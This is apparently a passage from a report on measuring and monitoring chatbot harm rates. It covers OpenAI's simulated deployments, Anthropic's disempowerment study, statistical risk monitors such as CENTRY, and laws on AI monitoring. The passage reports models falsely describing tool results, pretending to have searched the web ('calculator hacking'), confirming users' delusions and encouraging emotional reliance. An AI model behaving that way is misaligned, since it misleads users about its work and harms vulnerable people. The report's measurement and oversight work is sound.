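The simulation did better where behaviour changed, and was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For instance, false statements about tool results rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had forecast 198. It also predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. These results matter more than the overall average for deciding whether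 to release a model, because a provider most needs a warning when behaviour is about to change.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect the main cause was that the simulated replies came from a different software pipeline than the one that serves real users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Without any such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could remove much of the error.

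For harm that builds up over a conversation, the main limitation is that the new model writes only one reply. The user's messages are reactions to the older model, so the simulation can't show the user and the new model gradually influencing each other toward harm. This could partly explain why the forecast rate of replies that encourage emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate (10.6 versus 32.1 per 100,000), although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

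The forecasts also predict how often the judge will flag replies, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after release, a forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are wrong. Many of the categories occur fewer than 20 times per 100,000 replies, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would account for half or more of those cases.

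The method can also miss rare problems and unusual traffic. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 0.003%. This is higher than the 0.0004% limit given by the rule of three because they counted on their audit to notice a new type only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. The data exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their chats. People may well discuss their most sensitive problems in those chats.

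People outside OpenAI can try a less accurate version of the method using WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could lead people to form false beliefs, or to judge and act in ways that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. The study covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and its unit of analysis is the conversation.

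Researchers used Clio, a tool for studying conversations without reading them. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on scales from none to severe and wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Clio then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group for the researchers.

Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A typical case is Claude confirming a user's belief that a government is plotting against them. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

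The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company with more programmers among its users would therefore report a lower overall rate, even with the same model.

Besides measuring the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found that users had come to hold a distorted view of reality in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval: 0.045% to 0.052%). They regard such figures as a lower bound, because many people never return to the chat to say what went wrong.

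That interval is too narrow because it accounts only for sampling error. The first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. If it also kept 90% of the cases in question, dividing by 0.9 raises the estimate to 0.053%, which is outside the interval. Correcting for false alarms would lower the estimate, so it isn't certain to be a lower bound. In validation, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but that includes any moderate cases it rated as severe. If that happened often, the rate of severe cases could be quite different. The interval also treats all conversations as independent, although some probably came from the same users.

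User ratings would have been misleading. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is unusual in giving rates both per user and per message.

| Sign of distress | Users active in a given week | Messages |
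| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of the two suicide figures, the user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rates would count them twice.

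At the time, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of them is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the same 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. By September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, which would raise the estimate to 1.5 million. These increases come entirely from the number of users, because the percentage is still the one from October 2025. Both the users and the model have changed since then.

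MentalHealthBench is a set of 1,215 artificial conversations for testing models, so it can't provide a newer rate. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the conversations, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the benchmark's developers warn that its mix of topics does not reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT.

A weekly rate is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent each week, the yearly figure could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. OpenAI could find out by counting the users affected over a longer period.

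The OpenAI announcement gives no error rates or uncertainty intervals for these estimates. It says they may change materially as the methods improve, and that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.035% of users in a week, half of the 0.07% reported as showing signs of psychosis or mania would be false alarms.

Most importantly, the figures count people in distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. To estimate harm, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress and what happens afterwards. OpenAI says an update cut responses that fall short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but doesn't give the rate in real traffic before or after the update.

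The following rates all concern delusions or a distorted view of reality, and they are easy to confuse.

| Source | What counts | Unit | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues, for GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | Reply | 0.005% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The user shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The user shows possible signs of psychosis or mania | User active in a given week | 0.07% |
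| Sharma and colleagues | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information | Conversation | 0.076% |

The last two rates are nearly equal, but one is the share of people with symptoms and the other is the share of conversations in which the chatbot itself responded badly. Dividing the first rate by the second also doesn't show that ChatGPT responds badly to half of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania, because the two rates come from different models, months and judges, and a reply can reinforce a paranoid belief even if the user's message shows no sign of psychosis.

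## Tracking risk over time and combining different harms

Once a provider has a rate for each harm, it has to decide whether a week-to-week change is real. It also needs a way to judge the whole system when one harm becomes rarer and another more common.

### Why weekly testing misleads

Suppose a provider tests every week whether a harm has become more common, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true rate never changes and each week's data are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

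1 − 0.95^52 = 93%

The provider should expect two or three false alarms a year for each harm it tracks, or about one a week if it tracks 20 harms. If it retests all the data collected so far instead of only the latest week's, the tests overlap, and the chance of at least one false alarm per harm in a year falls to around 30%. That chance keeps growing for as long as the testing continues.

The simplest way to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% is to divide the 5% equally among the 52 tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each. A rise then has to reach about 3.1 standard errors to trigger an alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single test. The provider also has to fix the number of tests in advance. Anytime-valid methods such as the e-process don't require this, because their limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks.

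Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor of this kind in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021). They argue that a monitor should also ignore benign changes. For example, a surge of questions about a football tournament changes the traffic but doesn't necessarily make the replies more harmful.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needs true labels, which are expensive if people have to supply them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add cheap machine labels and correct them with a few true ones, as in prediction-powered inference. In their experiments, 16 examples arrive at each time step. One has a true label, and a machine labels all 16. The estimate for the step is

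η × machine's error rate on the other 15 + true result on the one − η × machine's result on the one

A result is 1 if the deployed model made an error and 0 if not, and η controls how much weight the machine labels get. The monitor chooses η using only data from earlier steps, which keeps the estimate right on average even if the machine labels are poor.

The monitor then averages the estimates from all steps so far and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. This gives a lower bound on the running risk, the average true risk since monitoring began. With a chosen probability, the bound holds at every step, however long the monitoring lasts. Data from a period of acceptable performance provide an upper bound on the baseline risk, and the monitor raises an alarm when

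lower bound on running risk > upper bound on baseline risk + tolerance

If the baseline bound is 3% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the alarm sounds when the running lower bound exceeds 4%. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 5% chance that the baseline bound fails and a 20% chance that the running lower bound fails. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 25%, which is high but covers the whole monitoring period.

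In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200 onwards, and the true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The monitor, which used machine labels as well as true labels, raised its alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only true labels raised its alarm at about step 530, so the machine labels shortened the delay by about 12%. In an image test, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the two monitors raised their alarms at about steps 760 and 800 respectively. A monitor without any new true labels never raised an alarm.

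How much earlier the alarm comes with machine labels depends on the labeller. In the question-answering test, it came at step 450 with labels from GPT-4.1. With the weakest labeller and a fixed η of 1, it came at step 528, hardly earlier than without machine labels. A poor labeller can even delay the alarm, because adding machine labels widens the range of possible estimates and therefore the margin.

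The running average also makes the monitor slow to detect an increase after a long period of low harm. Suppose the harm rate is 2% for 200 days and then jumps to 8%, and the limit is 4%. The running average takes another 100 days to reach the limit, so even a monitor that measured the harm rate perfectly would not raise an alert before then. A provider could restart the average at each model update or use a cumulative sum that discards old harmless evidence.

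These experiments used standard test sets with fairly common errors, and rare harms would be much harder to track. Even a single test at the 5% significance level would need about 8,000 randomly chosen, hand-labelled conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting that a harm's rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. Machine labels would help little with a harm this rare.

### Did the new model cause the rise?

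Williams and colleagues compared how much the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour varied between weeks with the same ChatGPT model and between one model and the next. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, variation was larger between deployments, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) during deployments, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the model.

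A modest rise after an update is weak evidence that the new model caused it. Suppose a rate averages 20 per 100,000 replies, with a standard deviation of 5 between weeks. A rate of 28 in the first week after an update is 1.6 standard deviations above average, and chance alone would produce a week that high about once in 18 weeks. An average of 28 over four independent weeks would be 3.2 standard errors above the old average, which is unlikely to be ordinary variation. But a change in users or the system prompt during the same month could also have caused the rise.

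Simulated deployments can help separate these causes because they keep the users' messages fixed and replace only the model. When GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, the rate of hateful content in real traffic rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 replies. The simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, so the model probably caused much of the increase. By contrast, when GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1, sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 in real traffic but fell from 56.2 to 37.8 in simulation. Either something other than the model caused that rise, or the simulation failed to capture the model's effect.

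A more reliable test is to run both models at the same time and assign users to them at random. The models then have a similar mix of users over the same period, and the same judge can score their replies. If the judge were updated between measurements, a change in its scoring could be mistaken for a change in the chatbot.

### Adding up different harms

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define a system's risk as the sum, over all possible outcomes, of probability times severity:

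system risk = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Lᵢ is its severity. The outcomes must not overlap. If one reply counts as both harassment and hate, adding the two categories counts it twice.

This sum gives the same score to 1,000 harms of weight 1 and one harm of weight 1,000. A provider might accept that for small financial losses, but it is much harder to accept when the first case is 1,000 rude replies and the second is a death. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell which occurred.

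The choice of weights, which no measurement can settle, can also determine whether a system appears to be improving. Suppose minor harms fall from 1,000 to 800 a month while serious ones rise from one to two. The index falls if a serious harm weighs less than 200 minor ones and rises if it weighs more.

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes weights based on past losses:

index = sum of (1 − κᵢ) × λᵢ × Rᵢ

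Here Rᵢ is the risk in category i before safeguards, κᵢ is the share of it that safeguards remove, and λᵢ is the category's share of all past losses. If incidents fall from 100 to 20 a year after a safeguard is introduced, the estimate of κᵢ is 0.8. This assumes the safeguard caused the whole fall, although other factors may have contributed.

The weights λᵢ are a bigger problem because they are based on past losses. A catastrophe that has never happened gets a weight of zero, so it drops out of the index. And if Rᵢ already measures the size of losses, multiplying it by λᵢ counts severity twice. Two categories with losses of 90 and 10 would get weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and contribute 81 and 1, which reduces the smaller one's share from 10% to about 1%.

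A table of rates by severity avoids these problems because it keeps minor and severe harms apart and lets readers apply their own weights. It doesn't show whether overall risk has risen or fallen when some rates rise and others fall, but a provider can set a limit for each severity level in advance. For the most severe harms, the table may contain only zeros. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million (the chance is about 10%). Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily.

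### Bad months and shared causes

Dixon uses two tail measures from finance, which describe unusually bad periods. The 95% value at risk is the loss that 95% of periods do not exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of periods.

The table compares three invented services, all with an expected harm of 1,000 a month. Service A has many independent minor harms. Service B averages one independent harm of weight 1,000 a month. Service C usually has none, but each month there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes 100,000 minor harms.

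| Service | Single index | Rates by severity, long-run average | Value at risk, 95% | Average of the worst 5% of months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: frequent minor harms | 1,000 | 1,000 minor a month | about 1,050 | about 1,070 |
| B: rare severe harms | 1,000 | 1 severe a month | 3,000 | about 3,500 |
| C: faulty updates | 1,000 | 1,000 minor a month | 0 | 20,000 |

The single index does not distinguish between the three services. Long-run average rates by severity distinguish B from the others, but not A from C. Value at risk makes C look perfectly safe because 99% of its months have no harm. Only the average of the worst 5% of months shows the danger in C.

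C is dangerous because its harms share a cause. Conversations with a chatbot usually run on the same model, system prompt and safety filters, so one fault can affect a large fraction of them at once. For example, ChatGPT's calculator hacking appeared with the release of GPT-5.1.

At this scale, even a weak influence shared across conversations makes the monthly total much harder to predict. If a million independent conversations each have a 0.1% chance of harm, the expected monthly total is 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. If harm in any two conversations has a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation rises to about 1,000. An uncertainty interval that treats conversations as independent may describe this month well but be far too narrow as a forecast for next month.

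The weakness of tail measures is that they depend on events the provider may never have observed. Service C has a 70% chance of going three years without a faulty update, and an estimate based on records from such a period would put the average of its worst months at zero. The provider would have to work from scenarios instead and estimate how many conversations a bad update could reach before someone withdrew it. Releasing updates to 1% of users first would reduce C's 100,000 harms to about 1,000 if someone noticed the fault before the full release.

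### CENTRY

A shared cause is often hidden at first, and the provider notices only its effects. Latent-state models estimate such hidden conditions from observable data. CENTRY applies this idea to a whole AI system. It receives each of the system's inputs and outputs, along with a record of its own earlier interventions, but has no access to the system's internals.

CENTRY estimates four hidden states from this information. One changes quickly and follows the current interaction. The other three change slowly and represent risk from the system's datasets, its hardware, and its model or algorithm. This split is meant to distinguish brief anomalies from lasting problems. Each estimate is a bell curve, with a mean and a spread that expresses uncertainty.

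CENTRY then repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Surprise measures how unexpected the latest interaction was, as −ln(probability that CENTRY had given it).
2. Explain updates the hidden states and gives each of the three components a risk rating between 0 and 1.
3. Learn adjusts the model and the rules for intervening.
4. Predict forecasts the next interaction.

After the second step, CENTRY can intervene if a rating exceeds its threshold. It might block a data source, limit computing power, switch to a safer model or require human approval. Its main outputs are the three ratings, an intervention and a forecast. The ratings do not measure how many people the system has harmed or how badly.

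Banerjee and Raju stress that surprise is not a measure of harm either. In Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, for example, another flattering reply would not have been surprising. CENTRY therefore calculates the risk ratings at every step, whether or not the interaction was surprising.

CENTRY can learn to connect behaviour with its causes from a database of past cases in which evidence links a pattern of behaviour to a component. A case might record that odd answers stopped after someone disabled a particular data source. Few providers are likely to have many such cases.

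### CENTRY's example and guarantees

Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an invented assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When a clinician asks about combining two medicines, it replies that no special review is needed. CENTRY had assigned such confident, unsourced replies a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.22, above a threshold of 2.5. The estimated dataset state has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the dataset rating, which is the probability that this state is above zero, is 97.7%. The hardware and model ratings are 1.1% and 3.6%.

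CENTRY therefore disables an unreliable data source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may answer with high confidence. It predicts that the dataset rating will fall to about 2%. But Banerjee and Raju chose all the inputs to these calculations, including the estimated states and the effect of the intervention. The example shows how the arithmetic works and provides no evidence that CENTRY could find the cause of a real problem. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that they have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark data.

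The CENTRY paper proves 28 theorems, each under stated assumptions, several of which are demanding. The main safety result is that all three component risks stay within their limits for a chosen number of steps, with a chosen probability. It requires CENTRY's estimated probabilities of exceeding the limits to be accurate to within a known margin. For 95% confidence over 30 steps, splitting the remaining 5% evenly allows each component a 0.056% chance of exceeding its limit at each step. By the rule of three, checking a rate that low would take about 5,400 independent cases without a violation. It would also require knowing the true component risks in those cases, which CENTRY treats as hidden.

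The bound on detection delay assumes that CENTRY is given the hidden state's new behaviour from the moment it changes. In practice, a monitor would have to detect the change and estimate its size, so real delays could be longer.

The false-alarm bound applies to a single step, so it doesn't solve the problem of repeated testing. With a threshold three standard deviations above normal, it allows false alarms at up to 0.56% of steps, or about two days a year if the provider checks daily.

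To identify the component responsible, CENTRY also needs the components to affect the system's behaviour in different ways. A worse model and a worse dataset can both produce confident false answers. If their effects look alike, more conversations will not distinguish them, and the provider would have to change one component at a time.

### Dixon's belief states

Dixon's approach is simpler. It estimates a single hidden state of the environment in which an AI agent acts. A language model reads the latest evidence and gives a probability for each possible state. A Bayesian filter then combines these probabilities with the previous belief:

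new belief in state s ∝ (language model's probability of s)^η × predicted belief in s

The predicted belief is the previous belief adjusted for how often states change. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, limits the language model's influence on the filter.

Suppose a provider used this to detect a faulty update. The predicted belief in a fault is 5%, and the language model's estimate is 80%. With η at 0.5, the odds double and the new belief is 9.5%; with η at 1, they quadruple and it is 17%. A single alarming reading therefore has a limited effect, but repeated ones add up. If every reading reflects the same old evidence, the belief will rise too far. The language model's estimate may also already account for how rare faults are, in which case the filter counts that rarity twice.

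*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a companion paper, defines filtering risk as the gap between the agent's inferred belief and the ideal Bayesian belief. An agent with perfect forecasts and decision rules can still do badly if its beliefs about the current state are wrong.

Dixon turns beliefs into a risk score called Belief-at-Risk:

score = uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × conditional value at risk

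Uncertainty is 1 if the agent considers all states equally likely and 0 if it is certain of one. Dixon warns that a confident but mistaken agent can be high-risk, yet the formula gives a completely confident agent a score of zero. If an agent assigns a probability of 97% to one of four states and 1% to each of the others, uncertainty is 0.12, so the score is about an eighth of what it would be if all four were equally likely and the potential loss were the same.

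Dixon tested the approach on US share prices from 2021 to 2025, using four market states ranging from favourable to crisis. The score peaked between March and June 2025, a period of upheaval over tariffs and conflict between Israel and Iran. That is plausible for a measure of market uncertainty, but it is little evidence of how the score would behave in conversations, because share prices provide a measured loss every day, while harm from a chatbot often leaves no record.

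Banerjee and Raju see two main differences between CENTRY and their own work. CENTRY divides risk by its source within the AI system, and it acts on the result. This makes CENTRY more useful in principle, but it also requires estimating more from data that may not distinguish the sources.

### What hidden states add to tracked rates

A latent-state model could detect a shared cause before any single harm rate gives a clear signal, but a provider can also look for one by combining the rates directly. Suppose ten harm rates each rise by one standard error after an update. No single rise would trigger an alarm, but if the errors are independent, the combined rise is 3.2 standard errors. The provider can also compare rates by model version, data source and system prompt, and these comparisons are easy to check.

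The more distinctive benefit would be predicting what an intervention will do, such as whether disabling a data source will reduce harm. Neither approach has yet been shown to do this for a deployed chatbot. For now, providers would do better to focus on random samples, human labels and careful records of what changed and when. A latent-state model would need all of these anyway.

Two tests could change that judgement. The first would compare a model's forecasts of next week's harm rates with the assumption that this week's rates will continue. This is a hard test, since even OpenAI's simulated deployments did not beat the previous model's rates overall. The second, which Banerjee and Raju recommend, would degrade one component at a time and check whether the matching rating rises while the others stay stable.

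## What laws and standards require, and what they leave open

None of the laws and standards below requires a provider to calculate how often its chatbot harms people. Most require or recommend monitoring but let the provider choose the unit, the aggregation rule and the threshold. Any numbers they set are usually reporting deadlines or company sizes.

### Frameworks that organisations can choose to follow

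NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. One of its four functions, Measure, covers metrics, testing and monitoring. An organisation that follows it measures its most significant risks first, documents those it cannot or will not measure, monitors the system in production, and regularly checks whether its metrics are still appropriate. The framework does not prescribe any particular metric, and Mishra and colleagues point out that it specifies no way to aggregate risk across a session.

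NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 suggests actions for twelve risks of systems such as chatbots. One, which NIST calls human-AI configuration, includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement, so the profile covers harms that can build up over many conversations. But a provider could follow the profile by counting bad replies, bad conversations or affected users.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is stricter about process, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to decide what to monitor, which methods will give valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. The organisation must also keep evidence. An auditor can object to a missing plan or missing records but has no benchmark rate to compare the results with.

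The words "valid results" give an auditor some grounds to challenge a company's method. Suppose a company reads 100 random conversations a year, finds no harm and reports that its chatbot is safe. By the rule of three, that sample only rules out rates of harm above 3%, so the auditor could argue that the method can't support the conclusion.

### The EU's monitoring duty and its uncertain start

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring mandatory only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of these systems must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. They must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The article sets no metric or frequency for monitoring, but the monitoring system must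 be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

Most chatbots fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 72 would therefore cover a chatbot that screens job applicants, but usually not a companion chatbot.

It is hard to determine when the monitoring duty starts. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the three sections of Chapter III that define high-risk systems and set the requirements for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which belongs to Chapter IX, and that chapter is not among the exceptions listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*. On a literal reading, the duty has therefore applied since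 August 2026.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, reads it that way for one group of regulated products. But a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before the postponed dates.

The reform also made the duty more open-ended. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed that power, citing as one benefit that providers would have more flexibility to tailor monitoring to their organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply. If that template included fields for a unit, a sampling method and an error rate, it could still make results much more comparable.

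### The Code of Practice for the most advanced models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale manipulation. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

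Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can use almost any format. The chapter's examples run from a single word, such as "moderate", to a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. They must justify these choices and include a safety margin, and they choose its size.

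The chapter lists eleven example methods for monitoring after release, including user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. Signatories must consider these methods but don't have to use any particular one. If they run a chatbot on their own model, they must monitor the model as part of that chatbot. They must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, which allows outsiders to test some of the provider's conclusions.

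The chapter is more specific about reporting. Signatories must update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. For each relevant evaluation, they must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples can easily miss scoring errors. If an evaluation had scored 10% of its outputs wrongly, the five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a mistake (1 − 0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should.

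Signatories must report serious incidents within fixed deadlines, such as 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company with a poor monitor will become aware of fewer incidents and so report fewer. To reduce this problem, signatories must also look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and other outside sources.

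### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and publish a summary of the assessment when they release a new model. They must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's emergency office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

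New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

SB 53 does set one threshold, defining a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition fixes the severity but leaves developers to decide how to estimate the probability of such an incident and what probability to accept. It also excludes most of the harms discussed so far. If a chatbot worsened the delusions of 10,000 users in separate conversations, the total harm could be very large, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

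### California's count of crisis referrals

SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, comes closest to specifying a metric. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The first reports will cover 2026, so operators should already be counting the notices they issue.

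The law specifies the unit (one notice), the period and the recipient, but not how sure an operator must be that a user is expressing suicidal thoughts before showing a notice. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

This makes the count hard to interpret. Suppose two services each have 10 million conversations a year, including 10,000 in which users express suicidal thoughts.

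| | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Correct notices | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Mistaken notices | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Reported count | 108,900 | 14,990 |

Service A reports more than seven times as many notices, although its users are no more at risk. Service B misses half of the conversations in which someone needed a referral, yet a reader of the published data could easily conclude that B is safer. The gap in reported notices would grow if A repeated the notice after every later message and B showed it once per conversation.

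The number of users or conversations would help readers a little, because they could allow for the size of each service. The law limits the report to the listed items, which don't include that number, but an operator could publish it elsewhere.

An earlier version of the bill had two requirements that the enacted law lacks. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators would have had to report how often users expressed suicidal ideation or the chatbot prompted it. They would also have had to undergo regular outside audits and publish a summary of the findings. Counting how often the chatbot prompted suicidal ideation would have come much closer to measuring harm, and an auditor could have checked the detector's recall and false-alarm rate.

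The count is therefore only partly a fixed metric, and it measures how often a safeguard activates. It is a poor test of whether fixed metrics work in general. A better-designed metric would have a specified denominator, and operators would have to report the detector's error rates.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's interim measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

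The measures require providers to monitor individual users. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, explains that providers must promptly identify safety risks to users, while protecting their privacy, and intervene. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly faces a threat to life or health, or a large financial loss, the provider must take stronger action and contact a guardian or emergency contact where necessary.

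These triggers are qualitative, so a provider still has to decide what score counts as an extreme emotion. They also don't specify whether one message is enough, which matters in a service built around continuing emotional interaction.

The fixed numbers concern the size of the service. Providers must carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial regulator when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, when they launch or add human-like features, or when they make major technical changes. A regulator that receives many assessments could compare providers' methods, even if the results are not comparable.

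### The requirements side by side

| Text | Who measures | What | How often | Who sees the result | What it fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework, Measure function | Organisations that adopt it | Their most significant AI risks | Regularly, with no set interval | The organisation decides | No unit, rule or threshold |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Organisations that adopt it | Twelve risks of generative AI | No set interval | The organisation decides | No unit, rule or threshold |
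| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Whatever the organisation determines | The organisation determines | Management, and auditors if it seeks certification | No unit, rule or threshold |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's lifetime | Authorities that examine the documentation | No unit, rule or threshold |
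| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | Probability and severity of systemic risks | Continuously, with reports at least every six months for top models | The AI Office | Incident deadlines; signatories set their own risk thresholds |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk and critical incidents | At each new model; every three months, or as scheduled, for internal use | The public and the state, depending on the document | The size of a catastrophe and incident deadlines |
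| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk and critical incidents | Incident reports within 72 hours | The public and the state, depending on the document | The size of a catastrophe and incident deadlines |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Crisis referral notices | Yearly, from July 2027 | The Office of Suicide Prevention, then the public | The unit, but not the detection threshold or a denominator |
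| China's interim measures | Providers of human-like services | Safety risks to individual users | Promptly, plus assessments at set events | Provincial regulators receive the assessments | The number of users that triggers an assessment |

Of the table's figures about users' conversations, only the SB 243 count must become public. A provider could comply with several of these texts and still have no estimate of how many people its chatbot harms.

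### What practitioners told NIST

NIST studied this gap in its March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI systems. For the report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants from companies, universities and other organisations. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by topic and by whether they described a gap, a barrier or an open question.

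The most basic finding is that monitoring lacks trusted standards. Participants said they had nothing to check their monitoring against, and some didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. They also wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for how far a system could deviate from them before someone reviewed it. Databases of AI incidents offer little help because each uses its own criteria. Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

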